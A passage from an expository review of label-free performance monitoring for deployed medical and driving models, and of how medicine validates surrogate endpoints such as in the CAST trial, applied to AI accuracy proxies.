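A monitor in a hospital or a car has to work under whatever changes occur there, and its users often need to know more than the model's accuracy. A radiologist, for example, needs to know how many cases of a disease the model misses, which an accuracy estimate doesn't show.

### Estimating missed diagnoses without labels

Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, extended two accuracy estimators to predict the full confusion matrix, which counts correct and incorrect answers separately for sick and healthy patients. They first estimate the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged scans that show the disease, and the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of unflagged scans that don't. If the model flags n₊ scans and leaves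 n₋ unflagged, then

true positives = n₊ · PPV, false positives = n₊ · (1 − PPV)

true negatives = n₋ · NPV, false negatives = n₋ · (1 − NPV)

The model's outputs give n₊ and n₋. To estimate the other two quantities, Flühmann and colleagues apply average thresholded confidence with separate thresholds for flagged and unflagged scans. They also apply difference of confidences separately to each group.

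Suppose a model flags 200 of 1,000 scans, with an estimated PPV of 70% and an estimated NPV of 95%. These estimates imply 140 true positives and 40 missed cases, so the estimated recall, the share of sick patients the model flags, is 140/180 = 78%. If the estimated NPV were 97%, there would be 24 missed cases. The estimated recall would then be 85%, and the estimated accuracy would rise from 90% to 91.6%. A small error in the estimated NPV can therefore affect the estimated recall much more than the estimated accuracy.

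The main test by Flühmann and colleagues was retrospective. They trained a separate classifier for each of three conditions on each of three public chest X-ray collections, two American and one Spanish. They compared each classifier's estimated accuracy with its accuracy measured from the labels, both on held-out scans from the same collection and on the other two collections. The estimates were off by 0.7 percentage points on average for the same collection and by about five points for the others.

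Average thresholded confidence with two thresholds did best overall. Mean confidence, the only method that others had already extended to these measures, estimated PPV badly because the models were poorly calibrated. The comparison depends on label quality, which is uncertain for the NIH collection.

### Simulated changes in images and prevalence

Flühmann and colleagues also simulated two kinds of shift for a model that detects pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. In one, they added two white vertical bars to some X-rays. In 80% of the training images, the bars were present if the patient had an effusion and absent otherwise, so the model could use them as a shortcut. The researchers then varied the share of test images that followed this pattern from 0% to 100%.

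The model's performance fell as fewer images followed the pattern. The estimates fell too, but not far enough, and they were too low when more than 80% of images followed it. The estimates were still better than on the CelebA photographs, probably because the X-ray model was less confident on images that broke the pattern.

In the other simulation, the researchers changed the share of patients with an effusion from the original 38% to values between 5% and 95%. All the estimators had trouble with this. The cause is easiest to see in a model with a recall of 80% that also wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients:

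| Per 1,000 scans | Flagged | PPV | NPV | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38% have an effusion | 366 | 83% | 88% | 80% |
| 5% have an effusion | 135 | 30% | 99% | 80% |
| Estimate at 5%, if PPV and NPV stay at their old values | 135 | 83% | 88% | 52% |

The model finds the same share of effusions as before, but an estimator that carried over the old predictive values would show a sharp fall in recall and miss the large drop in PPV. Real estimators adjust PPV and NPV somewhat as confidence changes, so their errors should be smaller than in this example. The original estimators, which estimate recall directly as a single number rather than from a confusion matrix, were close for recall but poor for PPV.

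If the hospital knew that only prevalence had changed, it could do better with Lipton and colleagues' correction for label shift, which recovers the correct prevalence of 5% from the share of flagged scans. Flühmann and colleagues compared only confidence-based methods. They recommend that hospitals also try to detect shifts and identify their type, since the best estimator depends on the type.

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reviews a study of seven models that predicted acute kidney injury over nine years. The models continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before, but their calibration got worse because both the frequency of kidney injury and its relation to the models' inputs had changed. A hospital that tracked only AUROC, which measures ranking, would have missed the problem. Accuracy estimators that assume stable calibration would also have become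 less reliable.

### Second opinions on brain scans

A radiologist reading a scan needs to know whether to trust the model's answer for that patient. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes Stanford's Ensembled Monitoring Model, which the same group published in 2025 to help radiologists make this judgment about commercial software that detects bleeding in the brain. Vendors seldom let hospitals see inside their products, so the monitor uses only the scan and the product's answer. Five other networks with different designs analyze the scan, and the monitor reports how many agree with the product, from none to all five. Low agreement is a sign that the radiologist should look more closely or ask a colleague.

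Fang and colleagues tested the monitor on nearly 3,000 recorded examinations and weighed the benefit of catching errors against the false alarms. When the product reported a bleed, the benefit was greater at every prevalence they considered. When it reported no bleed and bleeds were rare, the false alarms often outweighed the benefit.

An invented example shows why prevalence matters. Suppose the monitor flags 60% of the product's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. If 100 of 1,000 "no bleed" answers are wrong, it catches 60 errors and raises 90 false alarms. If only ten are wrong, it catches six errors and raises 99 false alarms. The monitor separates right from wrong answers equally well in both cases, but a radiologist would have much less reason to follow its warnings in the second.

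The monitor tended to fail on scans that are also hard for radiologists, such as those with very faint bleeds, which all five networks may miss despite their different designs. Performance improved as the researchers increased the number of networks from one to five, and they recommend using four or five.

The monitor needs no labels while it runs, but its developers needed labelled scans to train the five networks. More training data helped, although the gains began to level off at about a quarter of the full dataset. Performance also differed by patients' sex, age and race, so the monitor might not work as well at a hospital with a different mix of patients. The results concern individual scans, so they don't establish that average agreement would track a product's accuracy over months of use.

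### An alarm meant only for harmful shifts

Many changes in hospital data leave a model's performance intact, and staff who receive an alarm for each of them may start to ignore the alarms. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, designed Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M) to respond only to harmful shifts. It works in three steps:

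1. Train. The network's last layer learns a range of plausible outputs for each input instead of a single set of logits. The model's answer is the class with the highest average probability.
2. Calibrate. The developer draws many batches of unlabelled inputs from held-out source data. For each batch, D3M samples a number of alternative sets of answers and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the model's own answers.
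3. Deploy. D3M repeats the calculation on a batch of new inputs. It raises an alarm if the highest disagreement rate is among the top share α of the rates recorded during calibration.

Suppose that α = 5% and that 95% of the source batches had a highest disagreement rate below 18%. A new batch with a rate of 24% would trigger an alarm. A hospital that tested one batch a week would expect two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changed. Like Rosenfeld and Garg's error bound, D3M looks for alternative answers that fit the source data but contradict the model on new data. D3M doesn't have to train a new critic each time or keep the original training data, which may contain private records.

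Nguyen and colleagues prove guarantees for an idealised version of D3M. Among all available classifiers with a source error no higher than the model's, this version finds the one that disagrees with the model most. The proof covers yes-or-no tasks in which the correct label for each input stays the same. With enough training data, the false-alarm rate is at most slightly above α for shifts that meet their definition of harmless. For harmful shifts, the idealised D3M will probably raise an alarm, given enough inputs, if the highest possible disagreement is greater on the target data than on the source data. Otherwise, the chance of an alarm stays near the false-alarm rate regardless of the number of inputs. This failure is more likely when the model is inaccurate on source data, because classifiers with the same source error can then disagree with it on more of that data.

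The guarantee is limited because it defines a harmful shift by disagreement between classifiers rather than by lost accuracy. Suppose 30% of scans at a new hospital come from a type of machine absent from the source data. A second classifier could agree with the model on every source scan and disagree with it on every scan from the new machine. The shift would then count as harmful even if the model were right on all of those scans. The alarm is reasonable, since no one can know without labels that the model is right, but it shows that accuracy is uncertain, not that it has fallen.

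Nguyen and colleagues try to address this gap by proving that a large enough increase in disagreement implies a real loss of accuracy. Their proof requires an increase of at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the model's source error and κ is an upper limit on how much the probability of any set of inputs can differ between source and target data. But the inputs on which two classifiers disagree are one such set, so disagreement can't increase by more than κ. The condition therefore can't be met under any real shift, so only experiments support the claim that D3M ignores harmless shifts.

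The experiments include three public datasets on which models are known to lose accuracy. The table gives the share of tests in which each method raised an alarm. The tests used batches of 50 inputs and α = 10%. Detectron is an earlier method that also uses disagreement but needs the training data after deployment. The last two methods test for any difference from the source data.

| Method | Heart disease at other hospitals | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
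|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 66% | 4% | 89% |
| Classifier trained to tell the datasets apart | 98% | 4% | 59% |

The CIFAR-10.1 images look so much like the source images that the two novelty methods almost never raised an alarm, while the disagreement methods usually did. But D3M was less consistent than the others. Its detection rate on the heart disease data had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs.

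Every shift in that table is harmful, so the results can't show whether D3M ignores harmless ones. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues used hospital records and a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. They trained it on records from before 2018 and tested it on each later half-year. Its performance hardly changed, and D3M raised fewer alarms than the methods it was compared with, so detected drift did not coincide with lost performance in these records. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data, its performance fell clearly and every method detected the change. The evidence that D3M is better at avoiding false alarms therefore comes from one retrospective test on one set of records.

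Flühmann, Fang, Nguyen and their colleagues all used recorded data, so they could not observe whether staff in a working clinic would act on an alarm or how long they would take to find its cause.

### Safety cases and the limits of intended use

Developers of vehicles and aircraft usually have to justify a system's safety before using it, often with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In the process Hodge and colleagues describe, engineers identify the hazards of the whole system, work out how each component could contribute to them, and set safety requirements for that component. Tests then provide evidence that the component meets its requirements. The developer must keep updating the argument after deployment, because new conditions can make the evidence irrelevant.

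A safety case applies only within the operational design domain, the conditions for which engineers designed the system. The main role of OOD detection is to identify when the system has left those conditions, so that it can slow down, hand over to a person or switch to a simpler method of control. The score can do this without estimating accuracy, as long as it shows when the assumptions behind the existing evidence no longer hold.

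A model can give a wrong output even under its intended conditions. Hodge and colleagues describe a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside its operational design domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain but may have too few training images. The detector may also fail to learn a sign that appears often in the training data, because of how its developers trained it. Hodge and colleagues define OOD detection broadly enough to cover all three cases, but a score that measures only novelty could easily miss the last case.

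They recommend setting a numerical requirement for the OOD detector, such as a maximum false-positive rate at a given true-positive rate. Even a strict-looking requirement can produce many false alarms when unusual conditions are rare. Suppose an OOD detector catches 95% of frames from outside the domain and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If one frame in 1,000 is outside the domain, then 100,000 frames produce 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones. The requirement also doesn't limit the traffic-sign detector's error rate on accepted frames. Cheng and colleagues suggested using that error rate as evidence for a safety argument.

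In aviation, Dario and colleagues' runway monitors check separately for unusual conditions and for errors, but the researchers tested them on stored images, not in flight.

### Failure rates for each driving situation

Novelty isn't the only way to find out where a model is unreliable. Engineers can divide the operational design domain into situations that people recognise, such as rain at night, and measure the failure rate in each. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose this for components such as pedestrian detectors. Their method needs labels, because someone or something has to determine whether each detection was a success. For each situation,

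estimated success rate = (successes + 1) / (successes + failures + 2)

The added numbers keep a tiny sample from producing an estimate of 0% or 100%. In one test, the system missed the only truck in fog at night. The formula gives an estimated success rate of 33% instead of 0%, and CUBICS reports that this figure is highly uncertain.

Herd and colleagues tested the method retrospectively on images from BDD100K, a large collection of driving scenes. They counted how many of the people in the images a standard object detector found:

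| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

The overall figure barely reflects the poor result in fog, because only 22 of the 24,650 people appear in fog at dawn or dusk. With so few cases, a 95% interval for recall in fog is roughly 10% to 44%, and would be wider if several of the people appeared in the same image. A developer could collect more images in fog or restrict use of the car until the estimate improves.

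Success rates by situation can also be combined into an estimate for a new place:

overall success rate = Σₛ Q(s) · success rate in situation s

Here Q(s) is how often situation s occurs there, which weather records can show without labels. If fog at dawn or dusk accounted for 10% of the people and recall elsewhere stayed at about 65%, overall recall would be about 61%. This is importance weighting with weather and time of day as the groups, so it works only if the failure rate within each situation stays the same. Herd and colleagues give the example of people in dark clothing at night. If more people wore dark clothing, recall at night could fall while the estimate for night did not change.

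In a separate simulation with known failure rates and conditions that were always identified correctly, the estimates for eight situations approached the true values over 5,000 trials. On the driving images, deliberately counting some clear-day results as fog results made the detector look better in fog than it was. The number of situations also grows quickly as conditions are added. Ten conditions with two values each give 1,024 combinations, many of which would have few or no labelled examples.

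### What regulators and standards ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device. Its guidelines emphasise "prospective, statistically valid real-world performance monitoring", according to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025). An alarm for unusual inputs would not meet that description by itself, because it doesn't measure performance. Despite these guidelines, only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after deployment, according to a review cited in the paper.

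Fang and colleagues want policymakers to consider allowing deployment only if vendors make monitoring possible, perhaps overseen by a professional body such as the American College of Radiology. They present label-free monitoring as an addition to approval and accreditation, and acknowledge that tracking uncertainty is only one part of oversight.

In driving, the UL 4600 safety standard gives label-free quantities a limited role. Herd and Heinemann (2026) explain in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* that the standard links claims in a safety case to safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and crossing the threshold would contradict the claim. Some are lagging indicators, such as the number of accidents or driver interventions. Others are leading indicators, such as the number of low-confidence classifications,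 which can warn of a problem before anyone is hurt. Developers are meant to combine the two kinds, so a count of low-confidence classifications supplements evidence about outcomes but doesn't replace it.

Herd and Heinemann propose a rule for updating confidence in a claim as these measurements arrive. Confidence grows slowly while an indicator stays within its threshold and drops at once when the indicator crosses it. They demonstrated the rule in a driving simulator with a construction-cone detector that had found 2,334 of 2,440 cones in earlier tests. Their indicator was the share of nearby cones that the detector missed, and the simulator supplied the cones' true positions.

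On a real road, the cones' positions would usually be unknown. Using low-confidence classifications in place of missed cones would make the rule risky, because a cone the detector overlooks may produce no classification at all. Confidence in the safety claim could then grow even as the detector missed cones.

The ISO 26262 standard for road vehicles allows developers to use a record of successful operation as evidence. Herd and colleagues point out that the standard doesn't specify how to build such an argument for machine-learning components, whose failure rates depend on conditions and change over time.

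### The case for testing performance itself

Dolin and colleagues argue that developers should treat a change in the data and a loss of performance as separate hypotheses. If M₀ is a model's performance before deployment, M₁ its performance afterwards and τ the largest acceptable loss, the two null hypotheses are

no change in the data: P = Q

no unacceptable loss: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

With enough data, a test of the first hypothesis will detect even trivial differences. The second hypothesis allows for losses too small to matter. If τ is five percentage points, for example, a fall in accuracy from 92% to 89% is acceptable even if the data have clearly changed. Testing the second hypothesis requires post-deployment labels, which Dolin and colleagues recognise are often late, costly or unavailable.

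They use "statistically valid" to mean, among other things, that a test has known error rates. D3M partly meets this standard, because its developer can set the false-alarm rate for unchanged data. But D3M tests for disagreement between plausible classifiers, so controlling the false-alarm rate doesn't make an alarm evidence of an unacceptable loss. The same applies to tests of whether a model's outputs have changed. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 gave a different answer to 25.5% of questions from a radiology examination when researchers repeated them several months later. That figure alone doesn't show whether its accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same.

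The strongest reason to monitor without labels is speed. If a model predicts death within 14 days, its developers must wait two weeks to check each prediction, but D3M can examine a batch of patients on the day they are admitted. When diagnoses need expert review, an alarm can also help a hospital decide which scans to label first. Dolin and colleagues support research into such selective labelling and into using model uncertainty where labels are scarce, so the two approaches are compatible.

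The two approaches differ in what should prompt a performance check. Dolin and colleagues include a test for concept shift, which compares inputs and labels together and therefore needs new labels even when the inputs look the same. D3M's guarantee excludes concept shift, so a hospital that collected labels only after a D3M alarm could miss a loss of accuracy caused by a change in how a diagnosis is defined.

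## How medicine decides whether a surrogate endpoint is valid

Surrogate endpoints such as blood pressure or tumour size can make a medical trial shorter and cheaper than one that waits for an outcome such as survival, and the FDA approves some drugs based on them. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) gives examples of success and failure. The FDA approved the diabetes drug Jardiance because it affected blood glucose, and results two years later showed that it also reduced deaths from heart disease. The FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it reduced plaque in the brain, but later results showed no benefit to patients.

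### The CAST trial

The failure that did the most to make the field cautious involved drugs that improved the surrogate but killed patients. After a heart attack, some people have frequent extra heartbeats that begin in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. These people have a higher risk of sudden death, so doctors gave them drugs to suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs also prevented deaths.

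The CAST researchers first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients and used portable heart monitors to see whether the extra beats decreased. The beats decreased in 1,727 patients. The researchers randomly assigned only these patients to a drug or a placebo for the main comparison, so everyone in it had already improved on the surrogate.

*Preliminary report* (1989) gives results after an average of ten months. Of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide, 56 had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The drugs multiplied the risk of death by 2.5 (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5). The researchers stopped this part of the trial. The final count, as summarised in Journal Watch, was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

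Extra heartbeats were a warning sign, but it was a mistake to assume that removing them would remove the danger. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026) reports that thousands of people had died because of this mistake by the time anyone discovered it.

### Prentice's criterion

In 1989 the statistician Prentice proposed the first formal definition of a valid surrogate: a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, review the conditions he derived from this. Let Z be the treatment a patient receives, S the surrogate and Y the outcome. The main condition is

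P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

For a surrogate endpoint to be valid, knowing which treatment a patient received must add no information about the outcome once a doctor knows the patient's surrogate value. The surrogate must also predict the outcome, and a treatment effect on the surrogate must lead to an effect on the outcome.

An invented trial of two drugs shows how the condition works:

| | Patients with extra beats | Deaths among them | Deaths among other patients | Deaths overall |
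|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 50% | 8% | 3% | 5.5% |
| Drug A | 10% | 8% | 3% | 3.5% |
| Drug B | 10% | 12% | 7% | 7.5% |

Drug A meets the condition, because patients with the same surrogate value have the same risk of death on the drug as on placebo. Drug B suppresses extra beats equally well but fails the condition, because its toxicity adds four percentage points to every patient's risk of death.

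A trial can show that the two sides of the equation differ, but it can't prove that they are equal. With 100 patients per group, about six of the 90 patients without extra beats on drug B would die, compared with one or two of the 50 such patients on placebo. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, so researchers might wrongly conclude that drug B meets the condition.

*Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* discusses another problem, which arises when the surrogate and the outcome share a cause. Suppose that only the sickest patients still have extra beats after taking a drug. If researchers compare them with placebo patients who have extra beats, they are comparing very sick people with a more ordinary group, even though they assigned the treatments at random. The drug could look harmful among patients with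 extra beats when it isn't, or a real harm could go unnoticed.

Another drawback of Prentice's condition is that checking it requires the true outcomes, and a trial that has recorded those no longer needs a surrogate. The result for one drug also wouldn't show whether the surrogate meets the condition for another.

### The proportion of the effect explained

Few surrogates could capture a treatment's entire effect, so statisticians looked for a measure of how much a surrogate captures. *Tutorial for Surrogate Endpoint Validation Using Joint modeling and Mediation Analysis* (2025) defines the proportion of the treatment effect as

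proportion explained = indirect effect / total effect

The indirect effect is the part of a treatment's effect that occurs through the surrogate. Drug A lowers the death rate by two percentage points, all by reducing extra heartbeats, so 100% of its effect is indirect. If it also lowered every patient's risk of death by one point in some other way, the total effect would be three points, and 67% of it would be indirect.

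The name is misleading because the proportion can be negative or exceed 100%. Drug B lowers the death rate by two percentage points by suppressing extra beats but raises it by four through its toxicity. The net effect is an increase of two points, so the proportion is −100%. If the toxicity added only one point, the net effect would be a one-point reduction and the proportion would be 200%. If it added 1.9 points, the proportion would be 2,000%. When the total effect is close to zero, a small error in measuring it can therefore change the proportion enormously.

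Separating the indirect effect from the rest of the treatment's effect also requires assumptions about common causes. Random assignment makes the treatment groups comparable, but patients with different surrogate values may still differ in other ways that affect the outcome.

### Associations across patients and across trials

Around 2000, Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues developed the approach that *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* (Ge, Shohoudi and colleagues, 2026) describes as the best known. It uses data from many trials and separates two questions that a single correlation can confuse.

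Individual-level surrogacy concerns patients: does a patient with a better surrogate value tend to have a better outcome, after allowing for the treatment and the trial? Trial-level surrogacy concerns treatment effects: do treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more? If αᵢ is the effect on the surrogate in trial i and βᵢ is the effect on the outcome, researchers can fit the line

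βᵢ = a + b · αᵢ + error

The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in βᵢ that the line accounts for. Ideally the intercept a is zero, because otherwise the line predicts an effect on the outcome even for a treatment that leaves the surrogate unchanged. *Evaluation of Minimal Residual Disease as a Surrogate for Progression-Free Survival* (2026), a review of blood-cancer trials, explains that researchers consider a surrogate valid when the association is strong at both levels.

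Suppose five drugs lower a surrogate by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units and prevent 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3 deaths per 100 patients. If α is the drop in the surrogate and β is the number of deaths prevented per 100 patients, the best-fitting line is β = −0.7 + 0.7α, with an R² of 0.94. This is good trial-level surrogacy, but the R² does not measure how well the surrogate predicts which patients will die.

In CAST, extra heartbeats helped to predict which patients would die, but the drugs that suppressed them increased deaths. NICE, the British agency that advises on which treatments the health service should fund, warns in guidance quoted by Weir and Taylor that patient-level association alone is not sufficient to validate a surrogate.

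A single trial gives only one pair of effects, which is too little to test trial-level surrogacy. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under mild assumptions, researchers can rescale any variable the treatment affects so that its average effect matches the effect on the outcome. If a drug lowers some laboratory value by ten units and deaths by two percentage points, multiplying the laboratory value by 0.2 makes the effects match even if the two are unrelated, which only further trials could reveal.

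Even several trials may be too few to validate a surrogate. Germany's health technology institute, IQWiG, counts a validation study as highly reliable only if the lower end of the correlation's 95% interval is at least 0.85. In the example with five drugs, the correlation is 0.97, but the lower end of its interval is about 0.62.

The line may also differ between kinds of treatment. *A Bayesian hierarchical meta-analytic method for modelling surrogate relationships* (2019) presents a way to model such differences. Weir and Taylor describe a ranking of evidence in which biological plausibility is the lowest level and an association between the surrogate and the outcome in patients is the next. The top level requires randomised trials that measured treatment effects on both, normally for the same disease and class of treatment.

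Regulators often accept surrogates on much less evidence. Weir and Taylor cite a review of 194 cancer drug authorisations that the FDA based on surrogates between 1992 and 2019. The reviewers found no documented correlation between the surrogate and mortality for 61% of the authorisations, and a consistently high correlation for only 5%.

### The surrogate threshold effect

A high trial-level R² doesn't tell researchers how large an effect on the surrogate has to be before they can expect a benefit to patients. Burzykowski and Buyse proposed the surrogate threshold effect for this purpose in 2006. It is the smallest effect on the surrogate for which the line predicts a benefit even after allowing for uncertainty. With n earlier trials, it is the smallest α for which

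a + b · α − t · s · √[1 + 1/n + (α − ᾱ)² / Σ(αᵢ − ᾱ)²] > 0

Here s measures the scatter of the trials around the line, ᾱ is the average effect on the surrogate, and t sets the confidence level. This simple version leaves out the sampling error within each trial.

For the five drugs, the line predicts a benefit once the surrogate falls by more than one unit, but the threshold effect at the 95% level is about 2.6 units. A new drug that lowers the surrogate by two units would probably prevent some deaths, but the earlier trials don't rule out that it would cause some. If the trial results were more scattered, there might be no threshold, because the lower limit might never rise above zero.

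Hsiao, Tian and Parast point out that the threshold is of little use when there is only one earlier study, because it depends on how effects vary from study to study. It also assumes that the new treatment resembles the earlier ones, so a drug with a new toxic effect could pass the threshold easily and still be deadly.

### How a treatment can improve the surrogate and do harm

The surrogate paradox occurs when a treatment improves the surrogate, a better surrogate value goes with a better outcome, and yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. In the invented trial, for example, drug B reduces the share of patients with extra beats from 50% to 10%. If the placebo and drug B groups are equally large, 8.7% of all patients with extra beats die, compared with 5.6% of those without, so extra beats still go with a higher risk of death. But the drug raises overall mortality from 5.5% to 7.5%.

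*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three ways this can happen, taken from the epidemiologist VanderWeele. One is direct harm, as with drug B.

Another is a common cause. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules*, give an example in which higher values of both measures are better:

S = Z + αX + noise

Y = −Z + αX + noise

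Suppose half the patients receive the treatment (Z = 1) and half, chosen independently, have a favourable characteristic (X = 1), such as being generally fit. The treatment raises every patient's surrogate by one and lowers their outcome by one, while fitness raises both by α. The correlation between surrogate and outcome is (α² − 1)/(α² + 5), which is 0.80 when α is 5 and 0.94 when α is 10. A larger α strengthens the correlation, but the treatment still moves the two measures in opposite directions. The stronger correlation therefore doesn't protect against mistaking a harmful treatment for a beneficial one.

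The paradox can also occur if the treatment improves the surrogate in people whose outcome doesn't depend on it. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by ten points in 90% of patients, whose survival doesn't depend on it, and raises it by ten points in the other 10%, for whom each point adds half a percentage point to the risk of death. Average blood pressure falls by eight points, while the overall death rate rises by half a percentage point.

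Statisticians have found conditions that rule out the paradox. Hsiao, Tian and Parast note that a violation of these conditions is hard to interpret, because the paradox may be absent even when they fail. They also note that researchers can check the conditions only in a completed study, where they already know whether the treatment did harm.

### Using a surrogate in a new population

Researchers ultimately need to decide whether to trust the surrogate in a new study that doesn't measure the outcome. Hsiao and Parast show by simulation that the paradox can appear in such a study just because surrogate values have changed. In one setting, the surrogate averaged 3 without treatment and 4 with it in earlier studies, but 4.75 and 5.25 in the new study.

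An invented example shows how this can reverse the treatment's effect. Suppose the average outcome is 2S without treatment and 4 + S with treatment, where S is the surrogate and higher outcomes are better. In the earlier studies, treatment raised the surrogate from 3 to 4 and the average outcome from 6 to 8. In the new study, treatment raises the surrogate from 4.75 to 5.25 but lowers the average outcome from 9.5 to 9.25, even though the relation between surrogate and outcome within each group has not changed.

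That relation may also change. Hsiao and Parast estimate the risk of the paradox while allowing for this:

1. They use the completed studies to estimate how the average outcome depends on the surrogate, with one curve for treated patients and one for the control group, and how much these curves vary between studies.
2. They generate many pairs of curves that vary to the same extent.
3. They apply each pair to the surrogate values from the new study and calculate the treatment effect on the outcome.
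4. They report the share of these effects that are harmful.

This share is called the resilience probability, although a high value means that the surrogate is not resilient. The 2025 version of the method works with a single earlier study, but researchers then have to choose how much the curves may vary.

In simulations with ten earlier studies, the estimates were close to the true risks, averaging 0.568 when the true risk was 0.586 and 0.034 when it was 0.029. The test on real data is much less convincing. Hsiao and Parast used a comparison of two schizophrenia drugs and treated each of 28 psychiatrists as a separate study. The surrogate was an 18-item rating of symptoms, and the outcome was a 30-item one. They held out two psychiatrists and estimated a risk of 0.15 for the one whose patients showed the paradox and 0.02 for the one whose patients did not.

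They conclude that the method can distinguish such cases. But the standard errors were 0.345 and 0.308, far larger than the difference. The paradox in the first case may have been due to chance, since some of the 28 psychiatrists had as few as six patients in each treatment group.

*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different unknown, which is how closely a treatment's effect on a patient's surrogate matches its effect on the same patient's outcome. The data can't show this because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. Liu and colleagues consider a range of possibilities that fit the data and calculate how much of the variation in individual effects the surrogate explains in the worst case. They also weight the earlier trial's patients to resemble the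 new population in age, sex and kidney function, much as importance weighting does for inputs.

They applied this to kidney disease, using the change in kidney function after 18 months as a surrogate for the change after two years. The new population was the 255 patients in a trial of advanced disease, and they repeated the analysis with three earlier trials. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Earlier trial | Treatment | Patients | Worst-case share explained | Predicted effect |
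|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDRD-A | Low-protein diet | 584 | 0.28 (0.18) | 2.34 (2.75) |
| DAPA-CKD | Dapagliflozin | 4,041 | 0.60 (0.27) | 1.25 (0.72) |
| ALTITUDE | Aliskiren | 8,150 | 0.00 (0.25) | 0.00 (2.17) |

The effect measured directly in the new population was 1.66, with a standard error of 0.72. The surrogate is almost the same measurement as the outcome, taken six months earlier, yet the estimated support for it ranges from none to fairly strong depending on which earlier trial is used. The largest trial gave the least support. The estimates are uncertain enough that chance could explain much of this range.

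A value of zero means the data can't guarantee that the surrogate is useful, which is weaker than showing it is useless. A positive value doesn't by itself rule out the surrogate paradox for average effects. The method also assumes that patients with the same baseline characteristics would respond the same way in the new trial as in the earlier ones. This is doubtful here because the new trial compared two diets, while two of the earlier trials tested drugs.

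### From clinical trials to accuracy proxies

The medical framework carries over to accuracy proxies if each shift in the data, or each change of model, takes the place of a trial:

| Medicine | Accuracy proxies |
|---|---|
| Patient | Input |
| Trial | Shift in the data, or change of model |
| Patient's outcome | Whether the model's output is correct |
| Treatment effect on the surrogate | Change in the average proxy value |
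| Treatment effect on the outcome | Change in accuracy |
| Individual-level surrogacy | Input-level validity |
| Trial-level surrogacy | Shift-level validity, or model-level validity for changes of model |

Prentice's condition then requires that inputs with a given proxy value be as likely to be classified correctly after the shift as before it. The broader definition of pneumonia in the earlier hospital example breaks this condition, because the model's confidence on portable scans stayed the same while its accuracy on them fell.

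The surrogate paradox also has a counterpart in the earlier example, where confidence identified every error within each hospital, yet average confidence was higher at the hospital with lower accuracy. An evaluator who had tested confidence only on individual scans would have made the same mistake as the doctors who relied on extra heartbeats as a surrogate.

The comparison with medicine is imperfect, partly because the shifts a model meets at a new hospital aren't randomly assigned. In a trial, random assignment makes the groups comparable, so researchers can attribute a difference in outcomes to the treatment. A new hospital may have different machines, sicker patients and a different definition of the disease, and an evaluator who sees accuracy fall can't tell which difference caused the drop. A proxy that tracked accuracy there might fail at a hospital where only one of these had changed.

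When a shift is artificial or the change is to the model, an evaluator can observe both outcomes for the same input. They can run a model on an image with and without added noise, or run two models on the same image. Doctors can't do this with patients in a clinical trial, which is why Liu and colleagues calculate a worst case.

The harder problem is defining the population. Trial-level surrogacy treats the trials as a sample from a wider population of trials, which medical researchers can at least define by disease and class of treatment. No one has agreed on a population of possible shifts, and the result can depend almost entirely on which ones an evaluator includes. Suppose that in five shifts a proxy falls by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points and accuracy falls by 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3 points. These are the numbers from the five drugs, so R² is again 0.94. If the evaluator adds one shift in which doctors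 change a definition, and accuracy falls by 3 points while the proxy stays the same, R² drops to 0.07.

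## Validation criteria proposed for proxies in AI evaluation

Medical researchers can validate a surrogate endpoint across many trials, but few hospitals have labelled data from many distribution shifts. Technology companies are closer to the medical researchers' situation because they run thousands of A/B tests, which randomly show users either the old or the new version of a product and compare an outcome such as purchases. These tests are slow, so companies would like to base some decisions on a faster measure, and in 2026 several researchers proposed criteria for when they can.

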